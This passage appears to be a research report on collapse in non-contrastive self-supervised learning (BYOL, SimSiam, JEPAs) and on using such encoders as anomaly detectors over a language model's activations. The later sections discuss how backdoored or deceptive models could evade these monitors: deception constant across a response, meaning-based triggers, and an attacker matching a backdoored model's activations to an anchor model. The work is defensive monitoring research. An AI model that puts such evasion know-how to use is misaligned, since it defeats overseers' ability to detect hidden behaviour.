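4. Scale $q(z)$ and $z'$ to length 1 and compute the squared distance between them, which equals $2-2\cos(q(z),z')$.
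5. Swap the two views, repeat, and add the two losses.
6. Update the online weights $\theta$ by gradient descent, treating the target's outputs as constants.
7. Move the target's weights $\xi$ a little towards the online ones:

$$\xi\leftarrow\tau\xi+(1-\tau)\theta .$$

The number $\tau$ rises from 0.996 to 1 over the course of training, so the target's weights initially move 0.4% of the way toward the online network's weights at each step. After training, the researchers keep only the online encoder.

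Chen and He (2020), in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*, showed that a simpler version also works. Their method, SimSiam, has no slow copy. Both views pass through the same encoder (which here includes the projector), giving $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the loss is

$$-\tfrac12\cos\big(h(z_1),\operatorname{sg}(z_2)\big)-\tfrac12\cos\big(h(z_2),\operatorname{sg}(z_1)\big),$$

where $h$ is the predictor and $\operatorname{sg}$ marks a stop-gradient. Each output serves as a constant target in one term and as the thing to improve in the other. The lowest possible loss is −1, and an encoder that gives every photograph the same output can reach it.

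### Removing one part at a time

Both groups of researchers removed parts of their methods to see which ones mattered. To test each version, they froze the encoder and trained a linear classifier on its outputs for ImageNet, where random guessing is 0.1% accurate. The BYOL runs made 300 passes through the data and the SimSiam runs made 100.

| Method | Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Complete | 72.5% |
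| BYOL | No predictor | 0.2% |
| BYOL | Current online network as target, with stop-gradient | 0.3% |
| BYOL | Random target network that never changes | 18.8% |
| SimSiam | Complete | 67.7% |
| SimSiam | No stop-gradient | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | No predictor | 0.1% |
| SimSiam | Random predictor that never changes | 1.5% |

When Chen and He removed the stop-gradient, the loss quickly fell to −1 and the standard deviation of the scaled outputs fell to zero, so the encoder had collapsed completely. The frozen random predictor failed for a different reason: the loss stayed high and training never converged, so very low accuracy does not prove collapse.

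The random target network is fixed and its output differs between photographs, so a constant output cannot match it. The random network gives only 1.4% accuracy, but an encoder trained to predict its outputs reaches 18.8%. BYOL started from this result. A network that improves on its target can serve as the next target, and BYOL repeats this step continuously. Updating the target raises accuracy to 72.5%, but it also makes collapse possible.

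When Grill and colleagues removed BYOL's slow copy but trained the predictor at a higher learning rate, accuracy recovered to 66.5%. This resolves most of the apparent conflict in the table, where BYOL seems to need its slow copy while SimSiam works without one. The slow copy is therefore one way to let the predictor keep up with a moving target, and a faster-learning predictor is another.

Other parts of SimSiam affect accuracy without preventing collapse. Batch normalisation, for example, rescales values using the statistics of each batch. When Chen and He removed it from the projector and predictor, accuracy fell to 34.6%, but the encoder did not collapse. The complete method still reached 66.1% with batches of only 64 photographs.

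### A one-dimensional case

The effect of each part is easiest to see with single numbers. Tian, Chen and Ganguli (2021), in *Understanding Self-Supervised Learning Dynamics without Contrastive Pairs*, analyse networks made only of linear layers, and the following is a small version of their model. Let the two views of an input be numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $r$. The encoder multiplies its input by $w$, and the predictor multiplies the encoder's output by $p$. Without scaling the outputs to length 1, the loss is

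$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(pwx_1-wx_2)^2\big]=\tfrac12\,w^2\,(p^2-2rp+1).$$

Suppose first that there is no stop-gradient. If training takes very small steps, $w$ changes over time as

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-w\left[(p-r)^2+1-r^2\right].$$

The bracket is at least $1-r^2$, which is positive unless the views agree perfectly. The encoder's weight therefore shrinks towards zero, whatever the predictor does. With $r=0.9$, it shrinks at a rate of at least 0.19.

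A stop-gradient without a predictor doesn't help. Setting $p=1$ and treating $wx_2$ as a constant gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=-(1-r)\,w ,$$

so $w$ shrinks at a rate of 0.1. With neither device the rate is 0.2. Chen and He point out the same thing about their own loss: without a predictor, the stop-gradient halves the gradient but leaves its direction unchanged.

With both devices, the equations become

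$$\frac{dw}{dt}=p\,w\,(r-p),\qquad \frac{dp}{dt}=w^2\,(r-p).$$

Both weights now increase if $p$ is positive but smaller than $r$, and both decrease if $p$ is larger than $r$. Multiplying the first equation by $w$ and the second by $p$ makes their right-hand sides equal, so $w^2$ and $p^2$ always change by the same amount, and $w^2-p^2$ keeps its starting value throughout training.

Because $w^2-p^2$ stays constant during training, its starting value can be used to work out where training ends. With $r=0.9$ and a start at $w=p=0.5$, the difference is zero, so the weights stay equal and both rise to 0.9. With a start at $w=0.3$ and $p=1.2$, the difference is $0.09-1.44=-1.35$. For the predictor to come down to 0.9, $w^2$ would have to be $0.81-1.35$, which is negative. The encoder's weight falls to zero first, leaving the predictor at $\sqrt{1.35}\approx1.16$. For any positive starting value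 of $p$, the encoder collapses if $p^2-w^2$ is initially at least $r^2$.

The loss is misleading in both runs, rising from 0.044 to 0.077 in the successful one and falling from 0.013 to zero in the collapsed one. The stop-gradient changes only the direction in which training moves the weights, not the loss of any pair of weights, so $w=0$ still has the lowest possible loss. Whether the stop-gradient prevents collapse therefore depends on the starting weights and the training settings, and changing these may bring collapse back even if the loss function stays the same.

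The speed of the predictor is one such setting. If the predictor learns ten times as fast as the encoder, $w^2-p^2/10$ stays constant. The bad start at (0.3, 1.2) no longer collapses, but $w$ ends at only 0.16. The good start at (0.5, 0.5) ends at 0.55 instead of 0.9, because the predictor reaches 0.9 before the encoder has grown much. In the extreme case, the predictor is always optimal, so $p=r$ and the encoder does not move. Tian and colleagues saw a similar effect on the STL-10 photo dataset. When they recomputed the best linear predictor at every step, accuracy was about 40%, compared with 74–75% when the predictor learned by gradient descent.

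Weight decay also matters. With strength $h$, it subtracts $hw$ from the first equation and $hp$ from the second. If $w=p$, then

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=w\,(rw-w^2-h),$$

and the weights can come to rest away from zero only at

$$w=\frac{r\pm\sqrt{r^2-4h}}{2}.$$

Avoiding collapse requires $r^2\geq4h$, where $h$ is the weight decay. For $r=0.9$, any weight decay above 0.2025 makes collapse certain. At $h=0.1$, an initial value above 0.13 leads to a stable value of 0.77, and an initial value below 0.13 leads to collapse.

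A little weight decay can help, however, because it makes the difference $w^2-p^2$ fade over time, along with the effect of a bad start. With $h=0.01$ and a start at (0.3, 1.2), $w$ first falls below 0.01. Weight decay then slowly reduces $p$. Once $p$ is smaller than $r$, $w$ grows again and both weights settle at 0.89. Tian and colleagues derive the same kind of threshold for their linear networks, with a different constant because their views have a variance larger than 1.

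With several coordinates, the correlation between views determines which directions survive. If the encoder and the predictor treat each direction separately, the equations hold for each one with its own $r$. At $h=0.01$, every direction with a correlation below 0.2 then collapses, even if others survive, and the result is dimensional collapse. The choice of pairs therefore determines what the encoder keeps, including when the inputs are a language model's activations. A one-class detector that pairs each normal input with an unrelated normal input has $r=0$. The first equation is then $dw/dt=-p^2w$, so the encoder's weight can only shrink, even with a stop-gradient and a predictor.

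### Explanations of why it works

Researchers agree that the collapsed solution still exists in these methods, but they give different explanations for why training avoids it. Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL's updates do not amount to gradient descent on any single loss, so they need not end at a minimum. They also argue that an optimal predictor makes collapse unstable. With such a predictor, the remaining error is the part of the target that the online output cannot predict. An encoder cannot reduce this error by discarding information, and a constant output makes the error largest. This argument explains why the encoder doesn't collapse, but not why it learns. An always-optimal predictor worked badly in the experiment on STL-10, and in the one-dimensional case it stops the encoder from learning. Grill and colleagues themselves reached only 52.5% on ImageNet with an optimal linear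 predictor and no slow copy.

Chen and He hypothesize that SimSiam alternates between two steps, as if every photograph had its own target vector. Training first adjusts the encoder to match the current targets, then replaces the targets with the encoder's new outputs. The stop-gradient holds the targets fixed during the first step. Ideally each target would be the average output over all possible views of the photograph, and the predictor might learn to supply that average. This hypothesis does not by itself explain why different photographs keep different targets.

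Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *How Does SimSiam Avoid Collapse Without Negative Samples?*, tested and rejected the hypothesis that the predictor works by estimating the average output over views of an image. If it did, computing that average directly should work at least as well. When they replaced the predictor with an average over 10 or 25 views of each image, the encoder collapsed both times. They also showed that an asymmetric design is not enough to prevent collapse. SimSiam reached 66.62% accuracy, but a mirror-image version, in which the gradient flows through the side without the predictor, collapsed and reached 1%. A version with a predictor on both sides also collapsed.

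The one-dimensional case agrees with both failures. In the mirror-image version, the encoder follows $dw/dt=-w(1-rp)$. It shrinks whenever $p$ is below $1/r$, and training moves $p$ towards $r$, which is less than $1/r$. With a predictor on both sides, the encoder follows $dw/dt=-p^2(1-r)w$, so a positive $w$ never grows.

Zhang and colleagues offer another explanation. They split each output, scaled to length 1, into the average over the batch and a remainder specific to the input. Under complete collapse, only the average is left. They then compare SimSiam's gradient with that of the version with two predictors, and find that the difference pushes outputs away from the average and makes their coordinates less correlated, roughly as *VICReg*'s penalties do. They also report that a predictor that only adds a learned constant vector can prevent collapse. The linear theory of Tian and colleagues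 cannot explain that result, because it assumes data with a mean of zero and so leaves no average to remove. Zhang and colleagues' explanation rests on a conjecture about how each part of the gradient affects the encoder, which they support with experiments but do not prove.

Besides a zero mean, Tian and colleagues assume linear networks without biases, data that vary equally in all directions, and a predictor that is a symmetric matrix. Under these assumptions, they show that the predictor gradually lines up with the directions in which the encoder's outputs vary, so that each direction then follows its own version of the one-dimensional equations. They also observed this alignment in a real image network, and used it to design a method that calculates the predictor from the variance of the encoder's outputs instead of training it. On ImageNet, this method reached 72.4%, compared with 72.5%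 for BYOL's usual two-layer predictor and 69.9% for a trained linear one.

The symmetry assumption matters, because in SimSiam a symmetric linear predictor gave 0.1% accuracy, while an unrestricted one gave 68.1%. Tian and colleagues can explain the failure, since their condition for alignment may not hold early in training without a slow copy or a faster predictor. But they do not fully analyze the unrestricted predictor, which is the one people use.

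Halvagal, Laborieux and Zenke (2022), in *Implicit variance regularization in non-contrastive SSL*, start from the calculated predictor and ask what difference the choice of loss makes. Let $\lambda$ be the predictor's weight for one direction, which increases with the variance of the outputs along it. With squared distance as the loss, the output $\hat z$ in that direction changes in proportion to

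$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\hat z .$$

The variance grows while $\lambda$ is below 1 and shrinks while $\lambda$ is above 1, so it settles at a fixed level. With the cosine loss that BYOL and SimSiam use, the weights of the different directions converge to equal values, but the variance has no fixed level. In both cases, training keeps the variance up as a variance penalty would, although the loss contains no such term.

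The factor $\lambda$ in front also means that the network learns low-variance directions slowly. In the earlier two-coordinate example, the anomaly shows up in the coordinate that varies less, so a detector trained only briefly might barely learn that coordinate. Halvagal and colleagues propose a modified loss that makes the network learn all directions at similar speeds.

With a stop-gradient, no predictor and a squared-distance loss, Halvagal and colleagues predict that the encoder does not change, whereas Tian and colleagues predict that it shrinks to zero. The one-dimensional formula $dw/dt=-(1-r)w$ reconciles these predictions. Halvagal and colleagues average over the random alterations before deriving the result, which removes the differences between views and is equivalent to setting $r=1$. Real views differ, so shrinking is the better prediction. For the cosine loss without a predictor,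 Halvagal and colleagues predict that the encoder avoids collapse but learns impractically slowly. However, Chen and He saw it collapse. Halvagal and colleagues also assume linear networks and Gaussian inputs, so their account of the cosine loss helps explain the mechanism but does not reliably predict the outcome.

### Theories from 2025 and 2026

Sabby, Sui and colleagues (2025) argue in *Self-Supervised Representation Learning as Mutual Information Maximization* that the stop-gradient carries out the alternating steps, as Chen and He thought, but they revise the earlier explanation of the predictor. Mutual information measures how much one output reveals about another. A standard lower bound on it has one term that rewards agreement between views of the same input and another that penalises agreement between views of different inputs. BYOL and SimSiam use only the first term, and the researchers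 argue that the predictor stands in for the missing penalty.

Sabby and colleagues tested this on small colour photographs. Alternating steps without the penalty led to collapse, and adding predictors prevented it. They also trained SimSiam with the full bound but without its predictor, and it reached 88.43%, close to the original's 89.68%. The experiments show that either the predictor or the penalty can prevent collapse, but not that the two work in the same way. The supporting proof assumes that the first term is concave in the encoder's weights and that the penalty hardly changes as the encoder learns. They describe these assumptions as idealised and do not claim a guarantee.

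In *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) train the output vectors directly, without an encoder. Each sample and each class has a vector, and training pulls every sample towards its class. The classes stay apart as long as every sample clearly belongs to one of them. If even a small share of samples are pulled towards all the classes at once, the class vectors slowly merge into a single point. Similarly, in the one-dimensional case, a correlation $r$ below 1 makes the encoder without a predictor shrink at a rate proportional to $1-r$.

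Yao and colleagues then add a linear layer as the predictor. Without a stop-gradient, training can come to rest only in collapsed states, whereas with one it can also come to rest in states where the classes remain distinct. They tested this by training a real network on handwritten digits. Without the stop-gradient, accuracy on the training images rose and later fell, even though the loss kept decreasing. With it, accuracy stayed high and the loss levelled off at a higher value. The theory assumes that the linear layer has not already lost any direction, so it cannot rule out dimensional collapse. Yao and colleagues also warn that randomness in training can still cause an occasional collapse, especially in very long runs.

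*The Geometry of Projection Heads* (Chaudhry, 2026) instead studies the shape of the loss near a collapsed encoder. If the small network on top of the encoder uses a smooth activation function, such as Swish, the loss can curve downwards in some direction, which gives training a way to escape. Linear layers and ReLU units have no curvature of their own, so they cannot help training escape this way. In experiments that started close to collapse, networks with Swish recovered. Networks with ReLU stayed trapped when the learning rate was small and there was no batch normalisation, while linear ones sometimes drifted out.

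This seems to conflict with Tian and colleagues, who find that a linear predictor is enough. But Chaudhry studies the curvature of the loss, whereas the stop-gradient changes the updates. In the one-dimensional case with $p=0.5$, a tiny $w$ grows at a rate of $0.5\times0.4=0.2$ although the loss is lowest at $w=0$, so analyzing the loss alone would not reveal this growth. Chaudhry's proof also assumes that the predictor adapts much faster than the encoder, and that the error signal reaching it does not vanish near collapse. In the one-dimensional case the signal does vanish, because the prediction and the target both go to zero. Chaudhry's result is a good reason to prefer smooth activation functions, but it does not replace the explanations based on the stop-gradient.

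All these theories treat the predictor, or an equivalent, as essential. Lee and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Contrastive Representation Learning with Guided Stop-gradient*, had already found a substitute. Their method takes two views of each of two photographs and finds the closest pair of outputs from different photographs. Training moves each output in that pair towards the output for the other view of its own photograph, which the stop-gradient holds constant. Over time this tends to separate the outputs of the two photographs. With this method, SimSiam's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 67.9% to 69.4%, and Lee and Lee report that their version does not collapse even without a predictor. Because the method compares different inputs, it restores some of the repulsion between inputs that BYOL and SimSiam lack.

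### A stop-gradient in one-class detection

Belton, Hagos and colleagues (2023), in *FewSOME*, applied a stop-gradient to anomaly detection. Their detector learns from as few as 30 normal images and no abnormal ones. For each normal image $x_i$, the loss is based on

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f(x_i)-f(x_k)\rVert+\alpha\,\lVert f(x_i)-a\rVert ,$$

where $f$ is the encoder, the $x_k$ are up to three other normal images, and $a$ is a vector called the anchor. The first part pulls normal images together, and a constant encoder would reduce it to zero. The second part, which the researchers call Stop Loss, pulls every image towards the anchor. They compute the anchor once, as the untrained encoder's output for one normal image, and a stop-gradient keeps it the same from then on. A new image's score combines its distance from the nearest normal image with its distance from the anchor.

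*FewSOME* does not avoid collapse the way SimSiam does. SimSiam has a predictor, and its targets differ between inputs and change at every step. *FewSOME*'s anchor is the same for all inputs and never changes, much like the centre of the sphere in Deep SVDD, so a constant encoder can match it. Belton and colleagues therefore remove the bias terms, as Deep SVDD does, and their detector has the same weaknesses as that approach.

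The encoder's last layer applies a sigmoid function, which turns zero into 0.5, so an encoder with all-zero weights outputs 0.5 in every coordinate. The anchor therefore needs to be far from that point. Belton and colleagues argue that an all-zero encoder cannot match the anchor because the anchor is not zero, but even an anchor far from zero can be close to 0.5 in every coordinate.

The researchers report that their detector performs about as well as the best methods on images of digits, clothing, everyday objects and industrial products, although those methods train on far more data. This is encouraging for anyone with few normal examples, but it is little evidence about whether stop-gradients prevent collapse. Training stops once the loss falls by less than 0.5% for two passes, which leaves less time for a collapse to develop. For the industrial products, the researchers also reported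 each run's best result on the test set, which can hide a later collapse. They did the same for competing methods.

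## Applying these methods to a language model's activations

Image researchers train encoders on two altered copies of a photograph. Activation vectors cannot be cropped or recoloured, but the pair could instead come from adjacent layers, successive tokens, two wordings of a prompt or two models. A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a network that learns to predict the representation of one input from that of a related input.

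Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, work out which features an encoder keeps for a given kind of pair when the outputs are whitened and there is no learned predictor. With $k$ outputs, the lowest possible loss is

$$2\sum_{i=1}^{k}(1-\mu_i),$$

where $\mu_1,\mu_2,\dots$ are the correlations between the two members of a pair, from the highest down. The encoder reaches this minimum by keeping the $k$ most correlated features and dropping the rest.

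In the two-coordinate example, the abnormal activation at (5, 2) is average in its first coordinate and ten standard deviations from the mean in its second. Suppose the correlation between the members of a pair is 0.9 for the first coordinate and 0.5 for the second. A linear encoder with one output has a loss of 0.2 if it keeps the first coordinate and 1.0 if it keeps the second, so it keeps the first, and the abnormal activation looks exactly average. If the correlations were swapped, the same objective would produce a good detector.

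### Adjacent layers

Activations at adjacent layers are nearly the same, because each layer only adds to the residual stream. In the OPT family of language models, *Deja Vu* (2023) found a cosine similarity close to 1 between a block's input and its output. The block adds a vector that is much shorter than its input and roughly perpendicular to it. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) subtracted each layer's mean before comparing layers, since a large shared mean can inflate the similarity, and found that adjacent layers were more alike in larger models. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports that the similarity can exceed 95% in later layers.

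A predictor that copies the earlier vector is therefore hard to improve on. If the cosine similarity is 0.95 and the part added to the earlier vector is perpendicular to it, the copy accounts for 90% of the later vector's squared length. The encoder can make such pairs agree without learning anything about what the layer computes.

If an abnormal computation wrote something unusual into the stream at one layer, the relation between neighbouring layers would break only at that layer. Suppose layer 12 adds a vector that switches the model to a deceptive policy. The stream carries this vector onwards, so layers 20 and 21 both contain it and the relation between them holds as usual. A designer would need a detector at every layer, or detectors that compare layers far apart.

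Another option is to pair the vectors that adjacent layers add to the residual stream, which removes the shared copy. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports that these additions have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, so a layer tends to undo part of what the previous one added. At that value, the best rescaled copy of one addition accounts for only 4% of the next one's squared length. The encoder would have to learn more about the computation, although there might be little it can predict. An input on which the usual correction failed would stand out, but it is unknown whether misaligned computation causes such failures.

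### Successive tokens

Activations at successive tokens share information that stays the same throughout a text, such as its language, topic and style. If an encoder outputs only this information, prediction is trivial because the next output equals the current one.

*Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) uses videos of a moving dot to demonstrate the problem. The researchers trained networks on a million sequences of 17 frames, using either *VICReg*'s penalties or a loss that pushes different sequences apart. When the background noise changed in every frame, the networks learned where the dot was. When the noise stayed fixed within each video but differed between videos, they failed to learn its position, although a network trained to reconstruct the pixels still succeeded unless the noise was very strong. An encoder that copies the fixed noise has zero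 prediction error, enough variance and no covariance, which is all that *VICReg*'s three terms require.

*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) proves that no penalty on the distribution of individual outputs can exclude an encoder that represents only the background of each recording. If the background varies continuously from one recording to the next, then for any distribution the designer requires, some function of the background has that distribution. An encoder that outputs this function meets the requirement exactly, and because its output is constant within each recording, copying one output predicts the next without error. The result covers variance and covariance penalties, whitening and SIGReg. It does not apply if all recordings have the same background, because the encoder then has no variation in the background to use.

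Ordinary conversations differ greatly in topic and style, so an encoder trained on successive tokens could learn only to identify the conversation. It could still reveal a change partway through. *TrajGuard* (2026), a defence that also uses harmful examples, reports that jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat a model's safety training) make hidden states drift steadily towards malicious regions as the model writes. A model that was deceptive from the first token to the last would cause no such change, because its intent would be as constant as the topic, and the prediction error would stay low. The operator might still catch it by scoring where the encoder's output lies instead of the prediction error.

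Two remedies from work on physical systems might carry over to language models. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) trains the encoder to tell nearby moments from distant moments in the same recording. The background is the same at every moment and doesn't help with this task, so the encoder has to represent what changes. This works only if the recording covers a wide enough range of states. Zhang, Terver and colleagues instead add an inverse-dynamics term, which trains the network to recover a robot's action from two successive outputs. In a language model, the token written between two activations could take the place of the action. But this term preserves only information that helps identify the action. In a version of the dot experiment with three dots, a network trained this way located the dot it controlled with an error of 0.035, but located the stationary dot no better than chance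 (an error of 0.272, against 0.235 for chance).

### Paraphrased prompts

Two wordings of the same request are the closest match to two copies of a photograph. Balestriero and LeCun compared this kind of pair with one that is easier to make, using captions of 29,000 photographs. They trained one text encoder on pairs of different captions for the same photograph, and another on pairs of masked fragments of a single caption. They then estimated the share of each encoder's output, along its 32 main directions, that depended on the photograph rather than the caption's wording. The share was 0.804 for different captions and 0.655 for fragments. An operator could easily mask a prompt twice, but this trains the encoder to keep the prompt's wording.

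An encoder trained with paraphrases can do well by recognising topics. Prompts about cookery remain distinguishable from prompts about chemistry however an operator rewords them, so topics alone could supply many varied, highly predictable outputs. The objective doesn't favour features connected with the language model's intentions.

Whether an abnormal computation breaks the relation depends on its trigger. If a backdoor responds to a fixed string, a paraphrase will usually remove the string, and the model will process the two versions differently. The encoder has learned to ignore wording, so it would have to detect the trigger's effect on later computation rather than the string itself. If the trigger is a meaning, such as a biography implying that the user is a software engineer, it survives the paraphrase and both versions activate the backdoor. Deception triggered by a question's content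 would also survive. The method also adds computation, because the operator has to paraphrase every incoming prompt and run the monitored model twice.

### Two models

Two language models given the same prompt share their ordinary computation, so their activations are related, and a hidden behaviour that only one of them has would break that relation. The trivial predictor is a copy of the other model. Activation-matched finetuning already uses this pair, with the suspect model's activations as a fixed target. If a designer instead trained an encoder on both models' activations to make the outputs agree, the target would be learned and the encoder could collapse. Even without collapse, the encoder would favour what the two models compute alike on ordinary prompts, and might discard the features that would reveal a hidden behaviour.

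A misaligned tendency that both models acquired from similar training data would cause no mismatch. An attacker who knows the method can also try to remove the mismatch by training the backdoor with an added penalty that pulls the suspect's activations towards those of the public anchor model. In the experiments in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, this attack could not suppress the signal without weakening the backdoor.

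### Why an encoder that has not collapsed can still miss anomalies

A detector can fail even if the safeguards have kept its representation from collapsing. Those safeguards keep the encoder's outputs varied on normal activations. Detection also requires the encoder to respond to whatever makes an input abnormal, and no amount of variance on normal data can establish that it does.

With weight decay of strength $h=0.1$, the one-dimensional model of a predictor with a stop-gradient loses every feature whose correlation between views is below 0.63. We divide each coordinate of the running example by its standard deviation and again use correlations of 0.9 and 0.5. From a good start, the encoder's weight on the first coordinate settles at 0.77, while its weight on the second goes to zero. The output still has a standard deviation of 0.77 on normal data, so it shows no sign of collapse. But the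 detector now ignores the second coordinate, which is harder to predict, and maps the abnormal activation at (5, 2) exactly to the mean.

The problem is worse for directions along which normal activations have no component. The training data provide no gradient for a linear encoder's weights on those directions, so weight decay shrinks the weights in proportion to $e^{-ht}$, where $t$ is the training time. An anomaly that appears only in those directions would be easier to detect with the untrained encoder than with the trained one.

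Whitening prevents such shrinkage in the outputs, but a nonlinear encoder can still make every output a polynomial of the same coordinate, and for some choices of pair this is the best solution. If the pairs are Gaussian, suitable polynomials of the first coordinate have correlations between views of 0.9, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.59 and 0.53. All six exceed the second coordinate's correlation of 0.5, so an encoder with six outputs has the lowest loss when it ignores the second coordinate. The abnormal activation's squared distance from the centre is then about 1.2, compared with an average of 6 for normal activations.

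Researchers usually see JEPAs' preference for predictable features as a strength. Littwin, Saremi and colleagues show in *How JEPA Avoids Noisy Features* that deep linear JEPAs favour features with high regression coefficients, which equal correlations when both views have equal variance. Zhang and colleagues use the preference in simulated robots by stacking several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. In a four-legged robot crossing a maze, the higher levels keep the robot's position but lose the pose of its legs, which move too quickly to predict far ahead. This helps with planning a route, but a monitor that read only those levels could easily miss a damaged leg.

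The same researchers also have direct evidence that avoiding collapse is not enough. They trained models on videos of real robot arms in many rooms, with and without SIGReg, and measured the effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in which the outputs vary. Without SIGReg, the effective rank fell to between 1 and 14 out of 384. With SIGReg, it stayed high in every run, but unless the researchers also added the inverse-dynamics term, the models planned little better than a robot that does nothing. They trained only one model per setting, but the pattern fits their proof, since the room is a background that differs between recordings.

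Similarly, Otero, Mateus and Balestriero (2024), in *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection in the Wild*, found no correlation between a standard measure of rank and how well defects were detected in images of sewer pipes. Their training data included defects, so their setting is easier than one with only normal data.

### JEPAs trained on text

Dinh and Vo (2026), in *The JEPA Paradox in Language*, trained closely matched JEPAs on 100,000 images and 100,000 English sentences. The text encoder received a sentence with several short spans hidden, and a predictor then predicted the representations that a slowly updated copy of the encoder gave to the hidden words. Training used a stop-gradient on these targets and no variance or covariance penalty.

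The researchers used a lower bound on mutual information to track how much information the visible words gave about the hidden words' representations. On held-out sentences, the estimate never reached 0.35 nats out of a possible 7.6 or so, whereas for images it rose steadily. The text encoder's effective rank stayed at about 4.66 from step 2,000, then fell to 1.57 some time after training became unstable at step 9,340. Predictability had therefore stopped improving well before the representation collapsed. The two events happened in the same order in five runs on different samples of sentences.

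The healthy image encoder had an effective rank of only 4.7 to 4.85, almost the same as the text encoder's before it collapsed. Checking only the rank at that stage would have shown little difference between the encoder that was learning and the one that was about to collapse.

Dinh and Vo attribute the collapse to the ambiguity of language. Many words could fill a gap, and a predictor trained on squared error minimizes its loss by predicting the average of their representations. The encoder can reduce the remaining error by making those representations more alike, which discards the distinctions between the words. The order of events supports this explanation but does not prove it. Dinh and Vo also chose a training schedule that made the collapse easy to observe.

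They then trained text encoders on three million sentences and tested the frozen representations. The JEPA classified film reviews as positive or negative with 50.0% accuracy, which is chance, while BERT, a standard encoder trained to predict the missing words themselves, reached 81.9%. BYOL also stayed at chance (50.2%) when both views had hidden words, but reached 61.8% when one view was the original sentence and the other had some words replaced by plausible alternatives. VICReg did slightly better with hidden words (63.1%) than with replaced ones (59.1%). In this test, BYOL, which has no explicit penalties, depended much more on the choice of pair than VICReg did.

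JEPAs can still learn from text, however. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders by pairing different captions of the same photograph, and the encoders' representations matched those of an image network better than large language models' did. But 3 of their 36 runs with the default SIGReg weight collapsed abruptly when they did not limit the size of the gradients. A detector would take a language model's activations as input instead of raw words. Those activations already combine information from the context, which may make neighbouring ones easier to predict but may also make it easier for the encoder to rely on the topic.

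Changing a model's representations may not produce the effect a designer wants. In *Representation Without Reward*, Sengupta (2026) tested 22 JEPA-style losses, adding them one at a time while finetuning a one-billion-parameter language model to translate English descriptions into regular expressions (patterns for searching text). Several losses clearly changed the geometry of the hidden states. Some reduced the average curvature of the path the hidden states follow from about 2.0 radians to between 1.2 and 1.45. But accuracy hardly moved from its baseline of 50.7%. A loss modelled on BYOL, with a predictor, a slowly updated copy and a stop-gradient, added 0.6 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. A loss based on *VICReg*'s penalties seemed to add 2.7 points in a single run, but added only 0.4 on average over three.

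Sengupta concludes that no gain remains significant after correction for the number of comparisons. The largest gain, 2.5 points, is borderline. Its p-value of 0.003 becomes 0.066 when multiplied by 22, which is significant at one of the audit's two thresholds (0.10) but not the other (0.05). When Sengupta repeated the comparison, the gain was 2.0 points with a p-value of 0.09. The audit does not test detectors, because these losses trained the language model itself, but one of the losses shows how a degenerate solution can arise. It compares two halves of a response after a linear projection, and a trainable projection could bring the loss to zero by outputting zero for every input. Sengupta therefore froze the projection at random values.

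### A JEPA detector for vehicle tracks

*Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings* (Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a JEPA detector trained only on normal data. The data are 18,253 tracks of road users, each listing an object's position, speed and orientation, recorded twice a second by a self-driving car's sensors. The encoder receives a track with four time steps hidden, and a predictor predicts their representations. The target representations come from a slowly updated copy of the encoder, with a stop-gradient. Training uses no variance penalty. After training, the researchers take the largest value of each of the encoder's 32 outputs over the whole track and pass these values to a standard outlier detector fitted on normal tracks. The anomaly score therefore depends on where a track's representation lies, not on the prediction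 error.

The test set contained 3,841 normal tracks and an altered copy of each, in which the researchers had added about 5 metres per second to the speed at one time step. The table compares three outlier detectors on the raw tracks and on the encoder's outputs. The encoder results are averages over five training runs.

| Outlier detector | AUROC, raw | AUROC, encoder | Caught at 1% false positives, raw | Caught at 1% false positives, encoder |
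|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.521 | 0.861 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Angle-based | 0.594 | 0.877 | 1.0% | 23.4% |
| Gaussian mixture | 0.698 | 0.791 | 14.8% | 11.4% |

The encoder improved the AUROC in every case, so this kind of training can produce a representation that responds to anomalies absent from the training data. But at a 1% false positive rate, the Gaussian mixture caught fewer anomalies with the encoder's output than with the raw tracks. Even the angle-based detector, which had the best AUROC, had to flag 52.8% of normal tracks to catch 95% of the altered ones.

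The anomalies were also simple enough that a rule flagging sudden changes in speed might catch many of them, since a jump of 5 metres per second within half a second is an acceleration of about 10 metres per second squared. Taking the largest output over time may bring out such a jump even with an untrained encoder. The researchers did not test one, so their results do not show how much of the improvement came from the JEPA objective.

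### Detectors for language models

No published detector of misaligned computation appears to train an encoder on benign activations with variance or covariance penalties, or with a predictor and a stop-gradient. The closest is HyPE, from *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), which trains a one-class head on benign prompts only. The head fits a boundary in hyperbolic space around the outputs of an existing text encoder and flags prompts that fall outside it. HyPE is designed to detect harmful requests and doesn't read the monitored model's activations, so it could not detect a deceptive response to a harmless request.

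## Recognising a failed detector without abnormal examples

An operator has to decide whether to trust a detector before any known case of misaligned computation is available to test it on. The evidence must come from the training run, normal activations, or stand-ins for abnormal activations.

### Why a low training loss proves little

A low loss does not show that a detector works if a useless detector can also reach the lowest possible loss. *JEPA Policy* (2026) describes a robot controller that learns to imitate recorded actions and to predict its own future representations. When the researchers removed the imitation loss, the prediction loss fell by 97.7% within 1,000 steps. The effective rank fell from 181 to 24 out of 384.

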